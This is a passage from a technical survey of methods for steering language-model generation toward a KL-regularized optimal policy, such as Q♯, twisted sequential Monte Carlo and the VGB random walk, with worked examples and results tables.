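*Q♯* therefore collects data in rounds, an approach it borrows from imitation learning:

1. Start a response with the current guided policy, and stop at a random position.
2. Let the base model finish the response.
3. Score it, and attach the reward to every prefix from the switch onward.
4. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds, retrain the network on all of them, and use it to guide the next round.

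The guided start produces the kind of prefix that the network will be given in use. The base model has to write the rest because the twist is an average over the base model's continuations. If π* finished the responses instead, 99 percent of those beginning with B would earn a reward of 1, and the estimated soft value of B would be 0.998 instead of 0.819. This estimate would include the benefit of steering but not its KL penalty. The reward also can't serve as a label for prefixes before the switch, because part of the text that follows them was written with guidance.

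The target stays the same in every round because the base model doesn't change. In PPO, by contrast, the value network predicts the reward of the current policy, so its target changes with every update.

Using every prefix after the switch instead of only the first raised validation accuracy from 80.5 to 82.3 percent on GSM8K and from 64.5 to 67.4 percent on MATH. Prefixes from one response aren't independent examples, but the extra data evidently outweighed this. Zhou and colleagues saw no major improvement after the second round. The version of the algorithm in their proof also inserts a random token at the switch, so the network gets some data on tokens that both policies would rarely sample.

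### Comparing the losses

Zhao and colleagues tested four of these losses on small models in 2024. In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium continued the words "I bought this", and the target weighted each review by a classifier's probability that it was a one-star review. In the infilling task, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to write 15 tokens leading into a given 10-token ending. One network handled all the endings by taking the ending as an extra input. The results are averages over 2,000 endings.

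The first four rows of the table show policies that multiply the base model's next-token probabilities by the learned twists. The last two rows show, for comparison, policies trained directly by distributional policy gradients (DPG) and PPO. A later section explains how to estimate these divergences.

| Training method | Sentiment, KL(π ‖ π*) | Sentiment, KL(π* ‖ π) | Infilling, KL(π ‖ π*) | Infilling, KL(π* ‖ π) |
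|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

The contrastive loss came closest to the target in both directions on sentiment. On infilling, DPG did best and SIXO was slightly better than the contrastive loss. Infilling is unusual because ordinary sampling from the base model also gives exact samples from the target. When the base model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target for the ending formed by the last 10. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when such samples are available and the contrastive loss when they aren't.

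FUDGE did particularly badly on infilling, probably because the base model hardly ever writes a specific ten-token ending, so nearly all the labels are close to zero. In a third task, writing toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(π ‖ π*), at 0.98, and the contrastive loss had the lowest KL(π* ‖ π), at 1.07. These are the divergences the two methods minimize.

These early results come from short texts and models that are tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for longer texts and larger models. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* later adopted the contrastive loss. Tests on larger models mostly use classification, which suits tasks with a checker. In *Q♯*, classification gave higher accuracy than squared error with 8-billion-parameter base models. Guiding the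 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 1-billion-parameter network raised its accuracy on MATH from 60.6 to 63.1 percent, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1 percent. The older Llama 3 of the same size gained only about one point, and its accuracy under majority voting fell slightly.

Even a very small network can extract useful information from a large model. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a two-layer network on the hidden states of models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, with a cross-entropy loss at every token position. They used its predictions to abandon solutions unlikely to succeed. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 answered 16 percent correctly. When it abandoned 90 percent of its attempts, 64 percent of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34 percent for the baseline methods.

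With rewards of 0 or 1, these success probabilities determine the soft value for any β. But deciding when to abandon an attempt only requires reliably telling whether the probability is above or below a threshold, while guidance also depends on the ratios between the probabilities for different next tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such a small network could guide generation well.

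### The predictor inside a tuned policy

A developer who already has a tuned policy may not need a separate predictor. Rearranging the optimal next-token rule gives

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = V(sa) − V(s)

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive a more general form of this equation that allows a reward at every token. In the example, π* raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.561, and 0.2 × log(0.561/0.30) = 0.125, which matches the increase in soft value from 0.693 to 0.819 up to rounding. Choosing C next raises the value by 0.181 to 1, the final reward.

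We can thus measure changes in soft value by running the tuned model and the base model on the same text. We can't use the ratio of their probabilities to find the soft value of the prompt itself, or to tell which of two prompts has the higher value. Differences are enough to guide the choice of the next token, and Integrated Value Guidance used such ratios from a small tuned model to steer a larger one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step, improved the output of a model tuned with DPO. They showed that searching for likely responses in such a model amounts to searching for a high implied reward.

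All this assumes that the policy is optimal for the intended reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function, so the log ratio always measures changes in soft value, but possibly for the wrong reward. For example, the earlier policy keeps the base model's first-token probabilities and always follows B with C. Its log ratio is zero for both A and B, which implies that they have equal soft value, although their true soft values are 0.60 and 0.819. After B, its log ratio for C is 0.183, close to the true increase of 0.181. The accuracy of a policy's predictions can therefore vary from one prefix to another.

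Checking the implied values for consistency between tokens can't reveal this error. The average of π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) over the base model's next tokens is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always 1, so the implied values of any policy satisfy the recursion. The error appears only when we compare these values with the rewards of finished responses. As shown earlier, the reward minus β times the log ratio is the same for every response under an optimal policy, but under this one it differs between A and BC.

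Training on preference pairs can cause larger errors. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, so both rewards can fall while the difference grows. DPO scored zero on the path-finding task of Zhou and colleagues because it lowered the probability of the correct paths along with the incorrect ones. Rafailov and colleagues also found that implied rewards can decline during training, depending on the reference model.

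*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one response changes the implied reward of another. For each pair of tokens, the effect includes a factor that depends on which tokens they are. This suggests that the implied reward can depend on a response's exact wording as well as its meaning.

Ji et al. and Brown et al. use the same equation to train a policy and its values together. They set the value of choosing token a after s to V_θ(s) + β log [π_θ(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] and train it to match λ-returns by minimizing the squared error. Training these values therefore also trains the policy. Since π_θ starts as the base model, the log ratio is initially zero and no token has an advantage.

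Ji and colleagues train on stored responses. For a given policy, the correct V_θ(s) averages over the tokens that this policy would choose, but the stored data may contain those tokens in different proportions. If the policy is still the base model and 90 percent of the stored responses that begin with B continue with C, the fitted value after B is 0.9 instead of 0.4. Ji and colleagues correct the proportions with importance weights. The error disappears at the optimum, where every next token gives the same estimate of V(s).

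Brown and colleagues generate new responses during training instead. On summarization and dialogue with a 1-billion-parameter model, their method optimized J about as well as PPO and used the same amount of computation per update. A language model acting as judge chose the method's responses more often than PPO's. These results show that the loss can train a good policy, but they don't measure how accurate the implied soft values are.

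### One fixed logit-bias vector

The smallest predictor in this literature has one number per vocabulary token and ignores the prefix. Cohen and colleagues add the same vector δ to the base model's logits at every step. As explained earlier, this gives π* if and only if log ψ(sa) = δ(a) + c(s), where c(s) depends only on the prefix s.

The running example meets this condition because each token can follow only one prefix. Setting δ to 3 for A, 4.094 for B, 5 for C and 0 for D reproduces π*. Suppose there were another prefix, E, after which D earns 1 and C earns 0. The correction for C would ideally be 5 higher than the correction for D after B, but 5 lower after E, and no single vector can satisfy both requirements.

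Cohen and colleagues estimate δ by sampling responses from the base model and picking random positions in them. At each position, they divide exp(r/β) by the base model's probability of the token there and add the result to a running total for that token. Dividing each total by the number of sampled positions gives an unbiased estimate of the token's twist, averaged over positions and prefixes. They then add a small constant, take the logarithm and centre the result. The procedure needs only responses, rewards and token probabilities, not the model's weights or gradients.

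Dividing by the base model's probability corrects for how rarely it uses a token, but makes the estimates for rare tokens very noisy, because a single appearance of a token with probability 0.001 counts 1,000 times. The added constant pulls the estimates for tokens with little data towards a common baseline, although Cohen and colleagues still found some such tokens that the vector promoted only by chance.

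Their bound on the gain in reward subtracts R × ε × √(T/8) to account for using a fixed vector. With a 0/1 reward and a base accuracy of 30 percent, the bound can guarantee a gain of at most 0.21. For responses of 2,048 tokens, the subtracted term is 16ε, so the guarantee disappears once the error ε reaches about 0.013 across the whole vocabulary. The bound also covers only finite rewards, so it doesn't apply to their accuracy experiments, which gave incorrect answers a reward of minus infinity. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

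On 5,000 MATH problems, the vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.3 to 33.1 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2 to 28.9 percent, but the margin of error was about 13 points because the test used only 45 questions. Fine-tuning with GRPO reached 31.1 percent on GPQA with about 10 million trained parameters, compared with 128,000 for the vector.

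Cohen and colleagues also trained vectors to shorten responses. These are the average lengths on MATH, in tokens:

| Model | Base model | Fixed vector | GRPO fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The vector shortened responses by 5 percent for Gemma and 8 percent for Llama, and had almost no effect on Qwen. It mostly promoted tokens for stopping and compact formatting and suppressed tokens that introduce further explanation. As Cohen and colleagues lowered β, responses at first became shorter with no loss of accuracy, but eventually they stopped too early and accuracy fell, because the vector can't distinguish a redundant step from a necessary one.

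## Generating text with an approximate soft value

If the twists are exact, we can sample from π* by reweighting one token at a time. In practice we can only estimate the twists, from sampled continuations or with a trained network, and even small errors can add up over a long response. Other procedures use more computation to correct these errors, either by comparing several partial responses or by going back and deleting tokens.

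### Rejecting whole responses

Rejection sampling, described earlier, keeps or discards complete responses according to their rewards. It needs no estimates for prefixes, and the kept responses follow π* exactly. If the base model can produce a response that earns r_max, the average number of attempts per kept response equals the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses. In the example, this is 0.556/0.12 = 4.63, the ratio for BC. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls this largest ratio the sequence-level coverage coefficient and shows that an algorithm with no way of scoring prefixes can't do much better than rejection sampling in general.

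### Reweighting each token

Token-by-token reweighting draws each token from the optimal next-token rule, with an estimate ψ̂ in place of the exact twist. If the guide scores the whole vocabulary at once, each token takes one pass through the base model and one through the guide. If the guide can score only one candidate at a time, we can use rejection sampling for each token. We draw a candidate from the base model, accept it with probability proportional to ψ̂(sa), and draw again if we reject it. With exact twists, the number of draws per token is roughly at most the token-level coverage coefficient, which is the largest value of π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) over all prefixes and next tokens. In the example, this coefficient is 0.990/0.4 = 2.47, for C after B.

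The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. For BC, the ratio is 1.87 × 2.47 = 4.63. Sequence-level coverage can therefore grow exponentially with length while token-level coverage stays the same.

Suppose the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a hard constraint forbids c. The token-level coefficient is 0.5/0.333 = 1.5, whatever the length of the response. For 100 letters, the sequence-level coefficient is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. Sampling whole responses until one contains no c therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average, while redrawing each letter until it is not c takes about 150 draws in total.

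Sampling from the reweighted probabilities can also earn more reward than beam search, which keeps only the prefixes with the highest values. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with random strings of 0s and 1s. A string that starts with 1 earns 0.5. One that starts with 0 earns 1 if its second half is all zeros, and nothing otherwise. They choose β so that the twist is twice as high after 1 as after 0. Unless it keeps exponentially many prefixes, beam search drops every string that starts with 0 and always earns 0.5. The optimal policy starts with 0 a third of the time, and those strings almost always earn 1, so its average reward is about 0.67.

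### How small errors accumulate

Rohatgi and colleagues use the three-letter model to show what happens when the twists are slightly wrong. The true twist of a prefix without *c* is (2/3)ⁿ, where n is the number of remaining letters, and π* chooses *a* and *b* with probability 0.5 each. Suppose the estimate is 10 percent too high for every prefix ending in *a* and exact for all others. Token-by-token reweighting then chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524.

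This error is in the same direction at every position. The expected excess of a's grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation of their number grows only with its square root:

| Letters | Expected number of a's | Correct number | Excess in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 209.5 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

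The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At 10,000 letters it is almost 1, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Every response still satisfies the constraint, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

They also prove that if every estimate is within a factor κ of the true twist, J falls short of its maximum by at most 2Hβ log κ, where H is the number of tokens. In terms of soft values, errors of up to ε give a shortfall of at most 2Hε. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which is too large to be useful if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But this is a worst case. In the three-letter example, the bound on the KL divergence from π* is 0.19 per letter, and the actual divergence is 0.0011.

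The guide can also be useless when every estimate is fairly close to the true value. Suppose the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, the reward is the proportion of 1s, and β is 1/H. The optimal policy chooses 1 with probability 0.731. Now suppose the estimate for each prefix is the true twist of that prefix without its last token. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it doesn't depend on the newest token, so every candidate for the next token gets the same value. Reweighting then leaves the base model unchanged, and J is 0.5 instead of the optimal 0.620 at any length.

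Errors don't accumulate if the estimates are the exact twists of some other reward. The intermediate estimates then satisfy the backward recursion and cancel, as exact twists do, so the guided policy π̂ gives a response y a probability of π_ref(y) × ψ̂(y)/ψ̂(∅), where ∅ is the empty prefix. Comparing this with the optimum gives

π̂(y)/π*(y) = [ψ̂(y)/ψ(y)] × [Z/ψ̂(∅)]

If the estimates for finished responses are within a factor κ of the truth, each bracket is between 1/κ and κ. The probability of a response is then wrong by a factor of at most κ², no matter how long the response is.

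The three-letter estimates don't satisfy the recursion, because the estimate for a prefix is either 1 or 1.1 times its true twist, while the average estimate one letter later is always 1.05 times that twist.

The values implied by a tuned policy always satisfy the recursion. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this could explain why Liu and colleagues found such values more effective for choosing tokens than those from a separately trained network. But these values may be harder to learn accurately. A tuned policy that chose a with probability 0.524 would make a string of 400 a's about 120 million times too likely. By the κ² bound, some of its implied twists would be wrong by a factor of at least 11,000, rather than by 10 percent.

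### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted SMC generates K partial responses, called particles, in parallel:

1. For each particle, draw a next token a from a proposal q(a | s).
2. Give the particle the incremental weight w = [π_ref(a | s)/q(a | s)] × [ψ̂(sa)/ψ̂(s)]. If a ends the response, use the exact weight exp(r/β) in place of ψ̂(sa).
3. Resample by drawing K new particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising particles may be copied several times, and others disappear.
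4. When all the responses are finished, choose one in proportion to the weights from the last step.

We can set ψ̂ to 1 for the empty prefix. The method needs the reward of each finished response and an estimate of the twist. It generates K times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though the particles can run in parallel.

To see why the result targets π*, suppose first that we skip the resampling. We then multiply each particle's incremental weights together. Every intermediate ψ̂ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product is

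π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

This is the ordinary importance weight for a whole response, and it doesn't contain the estimated twists. Resampling preserves this weighting on average by replacing each particle's weight with a number of copies. A particle with twice the average weight gets two copies on average, and all the particles then have equal weights.

Zhao and colleagues show that the product of the average weights across all steps is an unbiased estimate of Z for any twists and any number of particles K. The chosen response approximately follows π*, and its distribution converges to π* as K grows. Better twists reduce the number of particles needed.

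The simplest proposal is the base model, which makes the first factor of the weight equal to 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that the proposal with the least variable incremental weights is q(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × ψ̂(sa). They call it the twist-induced proposal, and it is the same as token-by-token reweighting. The weight then becomes

w = Σ π_ref(a | s) × ψ̂(sa) / ψ̂(s)

This weight doesn't depend on which token we draw. It measures how far the estimates depart from the recursion, and equals 1 at every prefix if the estimates satisfy the recursion exactly. For the last token, the proposal uses an estimate of exp(r/β) instead of calling the reward model for every candidate, so the final weight includes the ratio of the true exp(r/β) to this estimate.

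We can test the correction by giving B the wrong twist. Suppose we use mean guidance, which chooses B with probability 0.136. This amounts to an estimated twist of exp(0.4/0.2) = 7.39 for B instead of 59.97, with exact estimates after every other token. Twisted SMC gives all particles the same weight after the first token, so there is no need to resample. At the second step, particles that chose B get a weight of 59.97/7.39 = 8.12, while finished A particles keep a weight of 1. The final choice then begins with B with these probabilities:

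| Particles | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 0.339 |
| 16 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.547 |
| π* | 0.561 |

In the three-letter example, the incremental weight is 1.05/1.1 = 0.955 after an a and 1.05 after a b, so resampling gradually removes the excess a's. Without resampling, the whole error would have to be corrected through the final weights, which would take about 85,000 particles for 10,000 letters by the earlier sample-size law. When the value lags one token behind, a particle that chose 1 gets 2.72 times the weight of one that chose 0, but only once it draws its next token. Twisted SMC can therefore use information that arrives too late for token-by-token reweighting.

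A drawback of resampling is that copies share everything written before the copying. After many rounds, all K particles may descend from the same early prefix, and a good prefix that disappears can't come back. Zhao and colleagues therefore mention the option of resampling only when the weights have become uneven. A common measure of unevenness is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Rohatgi and colleagues note that SMC methods for language models lack guarantees when computation is limited, and leave open whether these methods could match the guarantee for their own algorithm.

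### Agents behind an interface

The twist-induced proposal requires the base model's probabilities for all next tokens, which companies usually don't reveal for their commercial models. In Agentic Monte Carlo (AMC), Hwang and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the base model as the proposal. The two probabilities in the incremental weight then cancel, so the weight is the estimated twist after each step divided by the estimated twist before it, where a step is one action by the agent and the environment's reply. The method usually runs 15 transcripts in parallel and resamples at a few steps chosen by cross-validation.

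The value network learns to predict the future reward of a single sampled transcript, so it approximates the mean value instead of the soft value. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but report that the network performed well compared with a more compute-intensive attempt to learn the soft value. With enough transcripts and the true final reward, the weights would correct the error, as in the table above.

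Their main experiments don't draw the final transcript in proportion to its weight, however. They keep the transcript with the highest reward. The results therefore measure how well AMC searches for high reward, not how closely it follows π*. The natural comparison is with generating 15 independent transcripts and keeping the best:

| Task | Agent | Best of 15 | AMC with 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.562 | 0.625 |
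| Shopping | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| Shopping | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| Science experiments | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| Science experiments | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Crafting | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| Crafting | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

AMC did better in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the crafting game with GPT-5.1, where a single transcript already scored 0.691. Hwang and colleagues think the agent's short and confident transcripts gave the value network too little variety to learn from, so resampling sometimes removed good ones. Sampling transcripts independently avoids this risk because it removes none of them before the end.

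The method can also save money. On the science tasks, GPT-4.1-mini with AMC cost $0.06 per task and scored 0.673, while the best of 15 transcripts from GPT-5.1 cost $0.18 and scored 0.533. On the shopping and crafting tasks, the smaller model with AMC scored slightly lower than the larger one for about half the price or less. These figures don't include the cost of collecting transcripts to train the value network. To reduce that cost, Hwang and colleagues trained the network on transcripts from a small open model and used it to guide GPT-4.1-mini. The scores were 0.02 to 0.06 lower than with the agent's own transcripts, but still higher than the best of 15 on all three tasks.

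### Deleting tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which generates a single response but can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, in which each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and takes a random walk on this tree. From a prefix s, the possible moves have these weights:

- deleting the last token has weight ψ̂(s)
- adding the token a has weight π_ref(a | s) × ψ̂(sa)

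VGB chooses each move with probability proportional to its weight. It can't delete anything from the empty prefix, and the only move from a finished response is to delete its last token. The version in the proof also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that the walk settles into a stable distribution.

In the running example with exact twists, deleting B from the prefix B has weight 59.97, adding C has weight 59.37 and adding D has weight 0.60. The weights of the two additions sum to 59.97, so half of the moves from B are deletions. The recursion for ψ makes deletions half of the moves at every unfinished prefix except the empty one. The response is therefore as likely to shrink as to grow, and it takes H² moves on average to first reach H tokens, not counting steps where the prefix doesn't change. Reaching 1,000 tokens takes 1 million moves on average, compared with 1,000 for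 token-by-token reweighting.

Wrong estimates at unfinished prefixes don't change the walk's long-run distribution over finished responses. In the long run, the walk moves from s to sa as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to π_ref(sa) × ψ̂(sa). A finished response has only one neighbour, so if we use the exact reward there, the walk visits it in proportion to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the twist of B is 7.39 instead of 59.97, the walk spends a different share of its time at B, but it still visits A, BC and BD in the proportions of π*.

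The walk can also use a value that lags one token behind. In the earlier example with 0s and 1s, it has a 0.65 probability of deleting a 0 it has just added and a 0.41 probability of deleting a 1 it has just added.

VGB generalizes a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 to sample uniformly from the solutions to a problem, using only approximate counts of the solutions each partial answer leads to. With a uniform base model and a hard constraint, the twist of a partial answer is the number of solutions it leads to divided by its total number of continuations.

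The main guarantee assumes that the rewards of finished responses are exact and that every other estimate is within a factor 1 + ε of the true twist. Ignoring other logarithmic factors, the walk then needs about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ) steps, so a 10 percent error in the twists multiplies this bound by 1.46. After these steps, the walk is at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). If it is, the response's distribution is within δ of π* in total variation, and we can make δ as small as we like despite the errors in the twists. If the response is unfinished, we run the walk again, which brings the total to about H³ steps. A small change to the walk reduces this to about H².

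Both conditions are hard to meet with a trained network, which may be very wrong on a few prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a second result that requires only a small average error, measured on prefixes drawn from π*, and doesn't require exact rewards. Its guarantee is much weaker. It limits how much less likely most responses from π* can be than they should be, but with 1,000 tokens, a 10 percent error and δ = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 580,000. The bound on the number of steps also grows with the fifth power of the length.

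They show that some weaker conditions aren't enough for any algorithm that lacks access to the true rewards. The guide can have a tiny average error on the base model's responses and still contain no information about the responses that are more likely under π*. Even a small mean squared error in the soft value, on responses from both the base model and π*, isn't enough. This matters because training usually controls average errors of this kind.

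### Tests of VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first finished response, which saves time but makes the sampling inexact. Suppose we add a filler token after A in the running example, so that all responses have two tokens. With the wrong twist of 7.39 for B, stopping at the first finished response gives B a probability of 0.219. This is better than the 0.136 from token-by-token reweighting but far from the correct 0.561.

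One test uses strings of balanced brackets. A small language model learned from strings in which 80 percent of the brackets were square, and then had to complete a prefix of 16 round ones. It succeeded only 2.8 percent of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a value network on 10,000 of its attempts and drew 3,000 completions with each method, without using the true reward. "Steps" counts the tokens that each method generated or deleted per completion, including discarded candidates:

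| Method | Steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token reweighting | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Keeping the best of 8 tokens each time | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Sampling by value from 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was far more accurate than token-by-token reweighting and produced slightly more distinct completions, but took 23 times as many steps. Always keeping the token with the highest value was even more accurate but produced only 18 different correct answers. The momentum version, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by 80 percent.

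They also measured how closely the completions matched π* for 12 difficult prefixes, this time using the true reward at the last token, by comparing how often an opening bracket appeared at each position. VGB had a lower error than token-by-token reweighting for every prefix, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. The momentum version was no better than token-by-token reweighting on this measure. Rejecting whole completions, which is exact, took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. The approximate method therefore saved only about a third of the steps on these short responses, although the savings should grow quickly with length.

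In the code test, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had to write a test case for a short Python function. All the outputs compared were valid, so only their distribution could differ. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for token-by-token reweighting, with standard errors of about 8 and 7. The two methods were about equal in the types of object in the lists and the proportion of distinct outputs. In a separate comparison on this task, VGB was more accurate than token-by-token reweighting when the value network averaged the hidden states for all the tokens so far, but not when it used only the last one.

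VGB can also work without a trained network. The usual way to enforce a constraint on text is to block any token that violates it, which is token-by-token reweighting with a value of 1 for permitted prefixes and 0 for the rest. Rohatgi and colleagues asked the same Qwen model for a sentence without the letter "e". Blocking tokens can leave the model halfway through a word it can't spell correctly, and one output contained "hamburgars". For VGB, they multiplied the 0/1 value by a constant between 0.1 and 0.5 once for each token still to come, to roughly estimate the chance of continuing without an "e". The constant doesn't affect ordinary blocking, but it determines how often VGB deletes a token. Across a broad range of constants, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from ordinary blocking, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probability.

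## Measuring how close a policy is to the optimum

The average reward of a tuned or guided policy is easy to measure, but a high average doesn't show that the policy is close to π*. In the example, always answering BC gives an average reward of 1.00, while π* averages 0.819. A policy can also match π*'s average reward without being optimal. Answering A with probability 0.203, BC with probability 0.697 and BD with probability 0.100 also averages 0.819, but gives a J of 0.636, compared with 0.693 for π*.

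J is a better measure, because its shortfall from its maximum is β × KL(π ‖ π*). But the J of 0.615 that mean guidance achieves is hard to interpret without knowing that the maximum is 0.693. That maximum is β log Z, which we usually can't compute. The two tests that take the least compute don't require it.

### Comparing finished responses

Under the optimal policy, the quantity

β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)

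equals −β log Z for every response to a prompt. We can therefore test a policy without knowing Z, by checking whether this difference is the same for several responses. The test needs only each response's reward and its log-probability under the two models.

| Response | π* | Mean guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.693 | −0.558 |
| BC | −0.693 | −0.977 |
| BD | −0.693 | −0.977 |

Mean guidance fails the test, and its error is in the choice between A and B. The numbers for the two responses that begin with B are equal, so the choice between C and D is correct. The number for A differs from them by 0.419, which is how much the mean value underestimates the soft value of B.

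When the spread of the differences is small compared with β, the shortfall is about their variance over the policy's own responses, divided by 2β. For mean guidance this estimate is 0.052, while the true shortfall is 0.078.

In *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen and colleagues use the same condition as a training objective and estimate −β log Z in advance from base-model samples. They prove that if a policy meets the condition for every finished response, the soft values implied by its token probabilities are also correct at every prefix. A policy trained this way may meet the condition more closely on its training responses than on others, so a fair test needs responses it wasn't trained on.

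The comparison works only between outputs for the same prompt, because each prompt has its own Z. It also requires the probabilities the policy samples from, after any temperature setting or removal of unlikely tokens. For SMC and VGB, we can't compute an output's probability, because that probability is a sum over all the ways the algorithm could have produced the output.

The test's main weakness is that its result depends on which responses we use. If we draw ten responses from the mean-guided policy, there is a 23 percent chance that all ten are A, and the test then shows no difference. A policy that always answers BC passes every time on its own responses. But the condition applies to any response, so we can also test the policy on responses from the base model or other models. The always-BC policy would fail almost immediately on the base model's responses, because most of them are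 A, to which it gives zero probability.

### Checking a guide from one token to the next

We can check a trained guide by comparing its estimated twist for a prefix with the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. The two are equal when the twists are exact. If the guide scores the whole vocabulary at once, this check requires no sampled continuations or rewards.

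Mean guidance amounts to a twist of 7.39 for B, but the average twist one token later is 59.97, so the estimates are inconsistent by a factor of 8.1. We can't tell from this check alone whether the earlier or the later estimates are wrong, but here the later ones are exact because they are for finished responses.

A guide can pass the consistency check and still be wrong, because, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out, a consistent guide is exact for some reward but not necessarily the intended one. For example, a guide that outputs 1 everywhere is consistent but leaves the base model unchanged. We therefore also have to compare the guide's estimates for finished responses with exp(r/β). If both checks hold everywhere, the guide is exact, because the values for finished responses determine the values for all earlier prefixes. In practice we can check only a sample of prefixes. Values implied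 by a tuned policy are always consistent between tokens, as shown earlier, so only the comparison with the reward is informative for them.

The check can also indicate a problem where there is none. Suppose the estimates for all the tokens that can follow one prefix are ten times too high. The factor cancels when we normalize, so it doesn't affect token-by-token sampling, but it does affect SMC, which compares particles with different prefixes. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with twists that were free to vary by such a factor could give worse estimates of log Z than not resampling.

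### Bounding the partition function

To measure the shortfall itself, we need log Z. Suppose we draw K responses from a proposal q, which could be the base model or a tuned policy, and give each the weight

w = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

Let Ẑ be the average of the K weights. We saw earlier that log Ẑ is too low on average, so its average over many runs is a lower bound on log Z.

For an upper bound, we replace one of the K responses, in a random position, with an exact sample from π*, and compute log Ẑ as before. To see why this is too high on average, call the distribution of the original set of responses Q and that of the modified set S. The ratio S/Q is the average over positions of π*(y)/q(y). Since π*(y)/q(y) is w/Z, this ratio is simply Ẑ/Z. Therefore

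KL(Q ‖ S) = log Z − E_Q[log Ẑ]

KL(S ‖ Q) = E_S[log Ẑ] − log Z

Neither divergence can be negative, so log Z lies between the two averages. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) derives such pairs of bounds in general form, and Zhao and colleagues extended them to SMC. In the SMC version, Ẑ is the product of the average weights at each step, and each resampling step keeps at least one copy of the exact sample.

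In the example, with the base model as the proposal, the bounds multiplied by β are:

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.819 |
| 4 | 0.649 | 0.736 |
| 64 | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The true value is 0.693. At K = 1, the lower bound is the base model's expected reward and the upper bound is the optimum's. The bounds hold for averages, so a single run can violate them.

The gaps also limit the error of the sampling procedure. Suppose we draw K responses and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. If π_K is the distribution of the chosen response, KL(π_K ‖ π*) is at most log Z minus the lower bound, and KL(π* ‖ π_K) is at most the upper bound minus log Z. These limits hold because picking one response discards information about the rest of the set, which can't increase a KL divergence. For K = 4, the limits are 0.221 and 0.211, and the actual divergences are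 0.119 and 0.125. A small gap therefore guarantees that the sampling is accurate, though it can also be accurate when the gap is large.

For a tuned policy whose probabilities we can compute, log Z gives both divergences directly:

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − E_π[log w]

KL(π* ‖ π) = E_π*[log w] − log Z

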